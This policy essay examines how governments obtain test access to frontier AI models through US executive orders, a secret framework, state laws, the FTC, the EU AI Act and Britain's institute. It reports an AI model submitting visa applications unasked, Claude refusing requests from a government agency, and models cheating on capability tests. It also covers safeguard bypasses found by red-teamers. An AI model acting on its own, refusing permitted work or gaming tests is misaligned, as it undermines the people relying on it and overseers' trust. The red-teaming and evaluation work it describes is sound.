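OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview, at the US government's request. Such a preview gives officials time and keeps the model away from most attackers, but officials learn nothing about the model's abilities unless they also test it. A developer may find such a request hard to refuse when the government has stronger tools, such as the export-control directive that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

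Officials sometimes present a request as an order. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Five days later the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The task force called this a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but UA.News, in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish a failure to report. On 17 October, when Clayton gave a television interview, the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Unless a law or contract sets a consequence for not reporting,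 such a statement is only a request.

Governments can still get information by asking for it. Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. This disclosure is useful evidence of what a model does unasked, but it covers only behaviour the developer noticed. It doesn't show how much the model could help someone who wanted to attack the department.

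The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force may therefore propose new uses for agencies' existing powers and leave any new right of access to Congress.

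### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The main American arrangement for voluntary access comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

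President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for these reports in 2024, according to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Under the order's wording, the new access can begin up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. News reports often described it as up to 30 days before the model's release, which would be later. If a developer planned to supply partners on 1 March and the public on 1 May, the government could start testing on 30 January, three months before the public release. The wording also fits a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to chosen organisations and never put on general sale.

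Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the same as the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside testing. But 30 days is the maximum under the order, and a developer could offer only a week. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That would have left far more time for fine-tuning or repairing a faulty harness.

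The order doesn't specify whether the government gets a model with its safeguards on or off. It provides for "access", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and leaves the rest to the framework. Early access therefore lets the government test the model's underlying capability only if the developer agrees to lift the safeguards, as some developers have done under separate agreements with CAISI.

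The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Officials who wanted early access to that model would have to rely on a CAISI agreement or a separate request.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, makes the final decision on which models are covered after consulting other officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside the process can catch its errors. The NSA does, however, share the work of developing the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

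Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would take extra time and money, but it would let somebody else check the test questions while keeping them secret. Secrecy is useful because developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. There is less reason to hide the rules for choosing trusted partners, which Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish.

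A developer can legally ignore the arrangement. The order bars the government from using its access provisions to require a licence or approval for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a test couldn't sue under the order itself. Developers that want firm protection for their weights and methods need to write it into the access agreement.

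### A framework that the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and still declined to publish the framework although it was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the document was complete but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

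The best public description of the framework relies partly on unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers were to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The government would hold the models in high-security environments and log access in detail. The developer's employees might have only limited use of the models during the review.

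Results from testing a model when it is nearly ready for launch are more likely than earlier results to apply to the version that customers receive. An early checkpoint may improve a great deal before release, as Mythos Preview did between its two tests by Britain's institute. But a nearly finished service comes with its filters, so the government would have to ask for a second version without them. If testers find something alarming a week before the planned launch, the developer has little time to fix it and strong commercial reasons not to delay.

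The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. This matters little for testing alone, since the government can download those models after release, but it would miss the chance to examine them before attackers can download them. Nolan also found that smaller developers worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

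Critics object to the arrangement for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light regulation, feared that secret rules would turn into a licensing system in practice. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly, and has co-sponsored a bill to that effect. Publishing the framework without the classified tests would partly address each complaint, since companies could see what officials expected of them and outsiders could see which models escaped review.

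CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, is also releasing less information. It stopped publishing its reports on individual models over the summer, and by August members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press. Organisations outside the US government, such as a hospital in Ohio or a ministry in Canada, could use those reports to adjust their defences. Now they would not learn the results even if CAISI measured a model's underlying capability perfectly.

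### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives long extracts from the text, in which each company promises four things:

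- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord doesn't give the government access to any model. The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes a common way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor could also meet the accord's requirements without measuring a model's underlying capability. The promise is to assess whether the controls operate as intended, so an auditor might confirm that a classifier blocks 99% of attack requests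 without testing what the model does when the classifier is off.

The signatories later agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, but as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reported.

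The accord could still help a government that wants test results. Once an auditor has written a report, officials can ask the company for it, and a court or regulator with the right powers can demand it. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. A legislature that did so could also require things the accord does not, such as giving CAISI a copy of the audit and testing the model without its safeguards.

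### Access as a condition of doing business

Governments can get more from a developer if they have something it wants, such as a contract. Before signing, a defence ministry choosing a model for its analysts could insist on a helpful-only version for its own testers, logs of every rerouted request, and notice of every change to the filters. If the developer values the contract enough to agree, the ministry could test the model's underlying capability. The terms would bind only companies that want the contract, and the ministry would have to pay to secure the test account.

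The same leverage can make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse. According to the law firm analysis published by Mondaq (2026), participation in the June framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. A developer that takes part also gets a say in who receives its model early, but shares that choice with the government.

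Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware links his warning to a dispute from earlier in 2026. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The dispute explains why a developer might supply a model without safeguards and still describe its cooperation as not entirely voluntary, though it doesn't show that officials would misuse the June framework.

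Requiring an export licence is harsher, since it can close foreign markets to a company altogether. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic promised to cooperate on these and future models. Officials could make safeguards-off testing a condition of lifting such controls, but export law is a clumsy way to get it, because they have to threaten honest foreign customers' access to put pressure on the developer.

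### What state laws make developers publish

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

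Some information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are valuable because a company may be running an unreleased model internally with few safeguards, and governments could not discover this through a customer account.

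SB 53 requires developers to give the state documents but doesn't let the state run tests. The developer chooses the tests and doesn't have to report scores from both before and after safeguards, so it could comply by publishing a truthful summary based on weak elicitation. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a published assessment some of the force of an attestation. Developers can redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask to see it later.

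New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a safety framework and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Officials should check what the auditor has to examine under any state law that requires an audit. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own framework using only documents and interviews, but somebody has to run the model to confirm that its capability scores are right.

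The penalties are small for the largest developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion a year. A developer may care more about embarrassment, or about a court finding that it misled the public. Because SB 53 requires developers to publish on their own websites, any government can read what they publish without asking California.

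### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

An investigation lets officials ask for things that a developer would rather not publish. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, had confirmed an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories.

The FTC can demand internal documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. Suppose a company advertises that its model can't help with cyberattacks, but an internal report shows that the model solved 60 of 100 attack tasks with safeguards off. The FTC could obtain the report and investigate whether the advertisement deceived customers. It would then know the model's underlying capability without running its own tests, as long as the developer's testing was good.

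If a company never tested its model for a particular ability, the FTC has no test report to obtain. The FTC also has to connect its questions to a possible breach of the laws it enforces, so an inquiry is a poor way to track each new model and better suited to finding out whether a company knew something it left out of a system card.

### The European Commission's power to test a model

The AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, record the results and report serious incidents. The European Commission can enforce these duties through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

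Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires, including test results, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A formal request has to give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company can therefore tell a binding request from an informal question. By November, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Their answers could reveal a great deal about their models' propensities and containment, but the Office would get a measure of underlying capability only if it also asked for the relevant test scores.

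Article 92 goes further than any American instrument described here, because it lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can do this when the developer's information isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It has to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, which helps because the Office may not have enough specialists in hacking or virology.

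The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An ordinary API account would let it measure the available capability and, with skilled attackers, estimate the reachable capability. The further means could plausibly include an account with the classifiers off, since it uses the same weights as the commercial service. Access to a helpful-only version is more doubtful. The Commission could argue that it is an appropriate tool for testing the model, and the developer could reply that it is a different model that was never put on the market. Source code wouldn't settle the matter, because the code that runs a model doesn't contain the weights. The Act mentions neither weights nor helpful-only versions, so the Commission should explain in its request why a particular test needs a helpful-only version.

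Before it requests access, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If the developer already has a helpful-only version and good results from testing it, the Office might only need to repeat a sample of those tests. If the developer has tested only the filtered service, the Office has a reason to request access rather than rely on documents.

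Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or refuses access:

maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce it. A developer with a reasonable legal objection might therefore prefer to argue its case first.

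The Code of Practice specifies some of what the Act leaves open. Developers that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed could help the Commission argue that an ordinary customer account isn't "appropriate" access.

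These powers apply only if the model is on the EU market. If a developer supplies a dangerous model only to American partners, the Commission may struggle to show that the Act applies. Supplying even a few European companies could be enough for the Act to apply, because a model can count as being on the market without being on general sale. A developer that disliked a demand could keep its next model out of Europe, which would protect its secrets but leave European defenders without the model.

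### Britain's place in the queue

Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent, and in 2026 it also depended on the US government's. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a Bloomberg report. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

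Washington could have had a reasonable motive, since each laboratory with an account without safeguards is another place from which someone could steal access, and the first tests may show that a model needs tighter security than anyone expected. But the government that tests second can have very little time. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned launch and American officials take 30 of them, Britain has ten days, or about seven working days. The institute would then have to choose between its long network attacks and its biology tests, and would probably have no time for fine-tuning.

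The United States also stood to lose from the arrangement. Britain's institute is much better funded than CAISI, and it publishes many of its results. In December 2025 it released a report on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal bypass rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. American companies and agencies can use such findings as easily as British ones can.

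The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the restored access the next day. Asked whether it would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By 1 December the institute was reporting how GPT-6.2 Astra performed with its safeguards off, so the cooperation had again produced evidence that no customer account can provide.

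A British law could require developers to let the institute test any model they sell in the country. The institute could then test those models even if a developer no longer wanted to cooperate. The law would help much less if the American government told an American company to refuse the tests, because the company could avoid disobeying either government by delaying its British launch.

### What an ally can do with only a customer account

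A small allied country may have no frontier developer, no agreement and no law like the AI Act, but its cybersecurity agency can still buy access to a hosted model and test it on the government's own software. The tests show what the service can do for the agency's engineers. If the filters block too much of their work, the agency can apply for a trusted-customer programme, such as Anthropic's tiers for vetted security professionals, and run the same tasks again. The difference between the two results shows how much the ordinary filters reduced the model's performance, though the trusted version still has some safeguards.

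The agency can also bargain over its contract. A single ministry has little leverage, but a whole government or several countries buying together might get a log of which model produced each answer, advance notice of changes, a higher rate limit and written permission to run dangerous-capability tests. Developers already have most of this information, so supplying it takes them little effort.

To test without safeguards, the agency can run open-weight models on its own computers. The results show what attackers can already do with a model that nobody can withdraw, which is the baseline for judging how much any hosted model adds to their abilities. They don't show what the hosted model can do.

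The ally can get the rest of its evidence from other governments and from documents that the law makes public. It can read the risk summaries that SB 53 requires and the results that Britain publishes. It could also offer Britain's institute something in exchange for more evidence, such as a realistic simulation of its own electricity grid and two engineers to help run it. The institute could then test a model with its safeguards off on that simulation and share as much of the results as its agreement with the developer allows. The ally would learn whether its grid was vulnerable without holding the dangerous version of the model.

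The ally could also pass a law modelled on Article 92. A developer might leave a small market rather than comply, so the law would be more effective if several countries adopted it and accepted one another's tests. That would take years, and the ally's hospitals and power companies have to decide now what to fix. If Britain has shown that a model can take over a well-protected network from a foothold inside it, they can start closing off those footholds without waiting for their own government to test the model.

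## What fairness to developers requires

A government may have a legal right to make a demand and still treat a developer unfairly. But a developer that calls a demand unfair could mean any of six things, and officials can't answer the complaint until they know which:

- The burden is out of proportion. The developer has to spend or risk more than the answer is worth.
- The demand exposes secrets. These may be trade secrets, such as training methods, or security details, such as the subjects on which a filter is weak.
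- Competitors get unequal treatment. A rival with an equally dangerous model doesn't have to do the same.
- The demand punishes candour. The developer would have been better off if it had tested less or disclosed less.
- The developer doesn't know the criteria, or has no chance to correct a mistake before the decision takes effect.
- The government uses the access for other ends. It asks to test for danger, then uses what it learns to bargain over a contract, help a rival or attack another country.

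A government's demand can be fair to developers in one respect and unfair in another. For example, requiring every developer to publish its filters' exact settings would treat competitors equally but help attackers. The remedies also differ, since a government can pay for a developer's staff time but can't undo the leak of a secret.

### Five premises behind a demand

Suppose a government wants to test a hosted model with its safeguards off, to find out whether it could help someone shut down an electricity grid. To justify the demand, officials need to defend five premises:

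1. The government needs this fact.
2. Customer access can't supply it.
3. Less intrusive means would fail.
4. The access it asks for would supply it.
5. The cost is proportionate and falls equally on competitors.

The developer might first ask what officials would do with the model's score. Officials can answer by writing down, before the test, what they would do after a high score and after a low one. If a high score would lead them to require better protection for the model's weights, they need to know it. If they would do the same thing in both cases, such as telling power companies to fix the same weaknesses, they should drop the demand.

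The developer could also argue that skilled testers can learn enough through the ordinary service. Suppose officials would act if the model could solve 40 of 100 attack tasks, and hired attackers using that service have already got the model to solve 45. The government then knows enough to act and does not need a special account. But a score below 40 would not show that the model is under the threshold, because it may be able to solve more tasks than the attackers got it to solve.

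Even when customer access is inadequate, the developer may have already run a similar test. In that case, officials should often read its report or send an auditor to check the records. Documents are not enough if the developer never tested for the ability in question, or if it stopped testing while scores were still rising. Before asking for access beyond what customers get, officials should be able to say which of these applies and what they have already tried.

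Testers with good access can also remain unsure. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. The government can reply that a successful attempt would settle the question, and that hundreds of well-funded failed attempts would at least reduce the uncertainty. But that reply depends on the government's own competence, because a government with three testers and no isolated network can't credibly promise an answer.

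The objection to the fifth premise is that officials count staff time and ignore a small chance of an enormous loss. They can include that chance in a rough calculation. In an invented example, a remote test costs the developer $500,000 in staff and computing, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief misuses the testers' account and does $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $200,000, so the total cost is $700,000. If the government instead held a copy of the weights, and a theft would do $20 billion of damage, the same 1 in 1,000 chance would add $20 million. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows why limiting what a thief could take may do more to make a demand proportionate than reducing the paperwork. Whether the cost falls equally on developers depends on who else has to take the test.

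If one premise fails, the government may still have a good case for asking for less.

### The secret threshold and the trusted partners

Developers could complain that the voluntary American framework of 2026 has unknown criteria, because its threshold for covered models is classified. The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the token budget or to how testers treat refusals. If officials shared these details in confidence, a developer could tell them if the testers had used the wrong version or scored blocked requests as failures.

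The complaint is weak as long as a developer can refuse to take part without suffering for it, but it becomes serious if a contract or an export licence depends on the result. Developers also have reason to think ahead, since Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the arrangement mandatory.

When the government helps choose trusted partners, it also affects the developer's customers. If one of two competing security companies gets a powerful model a month early, it can repair its products and win clients while the other waits. But officials may know better than a developer which organisations would do the most harm if they failed. The same order sets up a clearinghouse to help distribute software fixes to operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, which a developer choosing by commercial value might overlook.

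There is no public evidence that officials have used this choice to retaliate against companies, as Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared they would. But while the framework is unpublished, retaliation would be hard for a rejected company to prove or for officials to disprove. Published criteria for partners and a written reason for each rejection would help both sides. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a developer might want them.

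### When the buyer is also the judge

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department insisted on the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

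The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. When the deadline came, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed within days. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of these powers, against a Swiss company with reported Russian ties.

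The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a model that refused to work during an operation could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that an appeals court accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

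Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. It also said officials were punishing it for its views on AI safety. The department could have bought another company's model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help it switch.

Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She struck down one of the two designations, blocked the wider bans, and found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what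 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the other, required malicious intent.

The surviving designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

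The evidence about refusals is weaker than it looks, because it seems to come from the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Lin's order describes what is apparently the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused while using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov has no real-time filter that can block a request. The incident is still some evidence about Claude Gov, since refusal training can affect it too, and the appeals court noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into its models.

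The department could have measured how often Claude Gov refuses, because it tests each new version before using it. If the model had answered all of 300 realistic military requests, a refusal rate above 1% on such requests would have been unlikely. This test could miss a rare trigger hidden in an update, the risk the department stressed by the end of the California case. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so that risk is a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

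The complaint that Anthropic had no chance to answer is well supported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memorandum in which he called the company a threat. He warned that it could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Two days after the date on the memorandum, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Anthropic later gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not disable or alter Claude in this way, and the department stopped relying on the claim.

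The law behind the surviving designation normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to Lawfare. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the written determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March. According to Anthropic's account in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA), the majority considered the missing steps harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may be true, since Hegseth had already announced that the decision was final, but giving Anthropic a week to reply could have kept a serious technical error out of the memorandum. Governments that test models need such replies even more, because a developer can often tell immediately that the testers used the wrong version.

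Anthropic's complaint about the size of the burden is partly right. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors went far beyond what the department needed, even if Claude was unreliable. Excluding Claude from the department's own supply chain is easier to defend, because a contractor might otherwise build it into a weapons system. Anthropic has estimated its losses from the designation at billions of dollars. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

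The two courts reached opposite conclusions about retaliation, so the complaint that the government punished candour remains unresolved. The case also involved a contract, and nobody has shown that officials misused access given for testing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer asked to lend officials an unfiltered model may reasonably want to know whether the officials negotiating its contracts will see the test results.

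### Who counts as a competitor

Equal treatment is hard to define when developers release their models in different ways. A rule about access burdens only developers of hosted models. They can fairly complain if they have to wait a month for a safety review while a rival publishes equally dangerous weights without one. The rival could reply that anyone, including its competitors, can examine its model. Requiring the same evidence about both models before release would be fairer than requiring the same procedure. That evidence is arguably more urgent for the open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it after release.

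Small companies have a different complaint, which is that supporting a test takes a larger share of their revenue. If it costs $500,000, that share would be 2.5% for a company with annual revenue of $20 million, but about 0.001% for one with $40 billion. Exempting small companies would be worse, since they can also build dangerous models. The government could instead apply the same capability threshold to everyone and pay small companies' costs.

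Foreign developers may suspect that a government wants to help its own industry. European rules for the most capable hosted models fall mainly on American companies because those companies make most of them. The rules don't discriminate if a European model with the same abilities would face the same test. The suspicion is more reasonable when the testing government also funds a domestic rival. Using independent testers who can't share what they learn with that rival would reduce it. In the United States, domestic developers face more pressure than foreign ones, because the government can put pressure on a company in San Francisco but has little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. It can at least test those weights and publish the results to show American companies that it holds foreign models to the same standard.

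### Inspectors who see secrets in banking and medicine

Governments already inspect companies that have valuable secrets. American bank examiners read loan files and internal risk reports. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year, while small, well-run banks are examined less often. Examiners' ratings are confidential, and a bank generally can't publish its own.

Confidentiality makes banks more willing to be frank with examiners, and it keeps a poor rating from starting a run. But it also leaves other people uninformed. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had found serious weaknesses that its depositors had no right to know about. If an AI testing body kept every result secret, hospitals could likewise be unaware of serious weaknesses in the models they use.

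Drug regulation is a better model for deciding what to publish. The US Food and Drug Administration sees how a company makes a drug, and its staff can face criminal penalties for revealing trade secrets. It still publishes much of the reasoning behind its approvals, including trial results. When inspectors find problems at a factory, they leave a written list, and the company usually has 15 working days to reply before the agency decides whether to send a formal warning. An AI regulator could likewise publish a model's score and the testing budget, keep the prompts secret, and let the developer respond to a draft.

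The comparisons with bank and drug regulation have limits. A leaked loan file can embarrass a bank and harm its customers, but a leaked account for an unfiltered model lets the thief use the model without its filters. A developer can change a hosted model's filters overnight, whereas an approved drug should have the same ingredients from month to month. Drug regulators have long-established standards for judging a trial, and AI testers still disagree about how to score a model that cheats on a test.

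The inspectors' interests also differ. A bank examiner has little use for a bank's loan files outside the examination, but an intelligence agency that tests a model's hacking ability may want to use that ability itself. Banks also get deposit insurance and access to emergency central bank loans, so they have more reason to accept intrusive supervision than an AI developer that gets nothing comparable in return.

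### Weights, remote tests or published scores

The six complaints can be used to compare three demands a government might make of the same developer. Under the second demand, testers get 20 business days of remote access to a version of the model without safeguards.

| Complaint | Handing over the weights | 20 days of remote testing | Publishing pre-mitigation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionate burden | Small effort, but a huge loss if someone steals them | Staff time, computing and perhaps a delay | Small, if the developer has already run the tests |
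| Exposure of secrets | The developer's most valuable secret | Dangerous answers and some signs of how the model works | Shows thieves what a stolen copy could do |
| Unequal treatment | Severe if rivals keep theirs | Slight if every model above a threshold faces the same test | Serious if developers test with different budgets |
| Punishment for candour | Slight, because officials run the tests | Slight, for the same reason | Severe, because thorough testing produces worse headlines |
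| Unknown criteria, no reply | The developer can't see how officials use the model | The developer can check the logs and dispute errors | Slight, because the developer writes the report |
| Use for other ends | Officials could use the model for almost anything | Logs would reveal much of the misuse | Rivals and politicians can quote the scores |

A demand for a model's weights is the hardest to defend. It is justified only if less intrusive means would fail, and they usually wouldn't, because remote testing can answer most of the same questions. The developer could also install the model on a locked machine in a government building, under agreed rules, and take the machine away after the test. That would address the government's best argument for getting the weights, which is that it can't type secret questions about weapons into a developer's computers.

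Of the three demands, publishing scores is the worst for candour because it rewards weak testing, even though it seems the mildest. Officials could set a minimum testing budget for all developers, but they would then have to check that developers had used it properly.

Remote testing is the best option when an important decision depends on one dangerous ability. Its main additional drawback is that it takes 20 business days, or four weeks. If officials begin while the developer is still doing its own final tests, the launch may not be delayed. They would then have to repeat some tasks on the finished version, in case it had improved.

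### Rules for a fair demand

A fair access agreement would limit what the government may do with the results. These limits matter most for what a model discovers during a test. Suppose it finds an unknown flaw in software that both hospitals and a foreign army use. A testing body with a purely defensive purpose would tell the software's maker, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The agreement should commit the government beforehand to having such flaws repaired. The government would lose some opportunities for espionage, which matters to a country with capable enemies.

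The Pentagon case suggests a second limit, which is that the people who buy models should not also judge their dangers. A defence ministry's contract staff can reject a supplier on their own authority, but a finding that the supplier threatens national security should come from officials who have no part in the negotiations. The government would need two groups of specialists, and they would sometimes take longer to agree.

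Officials should also get deeper access only as the risk rises. Every developer could report basic results, models above a published capability threshold could face remote tests, and officials could ask for fine-tuning or internal signals only when a failed test left an important decision unresolved. This keeps costs down for most companies, but officials will sometimes miss a dangerous model that scores just below the threshold. They could test a random sample of those models each year to estimate how often that happens.

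Confidentiality rules need an end date as well as penalties for leaks. A working bypass of the model's safeguards should stay secret until the developer has fixed it, but power companies may need the model's overall score within days. The government would have to pay for secure rooms and vetted staff, and it would sometimes have to defend a decision without showing all its evidence.

Before a finding takes effect, the developer should see the draft, the model version and the logs, and have perhaps ten working days to reply. The developer could use that time to lobby ministers, and officials can't always wait that long. In an emergency, they could impose a restriction first and hear the developer within a week. The restriction would end automatically unless they renewed it in writing. This emergency procedure would also have suited the dispute over Fable 5. The drawback for the government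 is that it might have to reveal something about a confidential source, or let a restriction lapse because it could not explain it.

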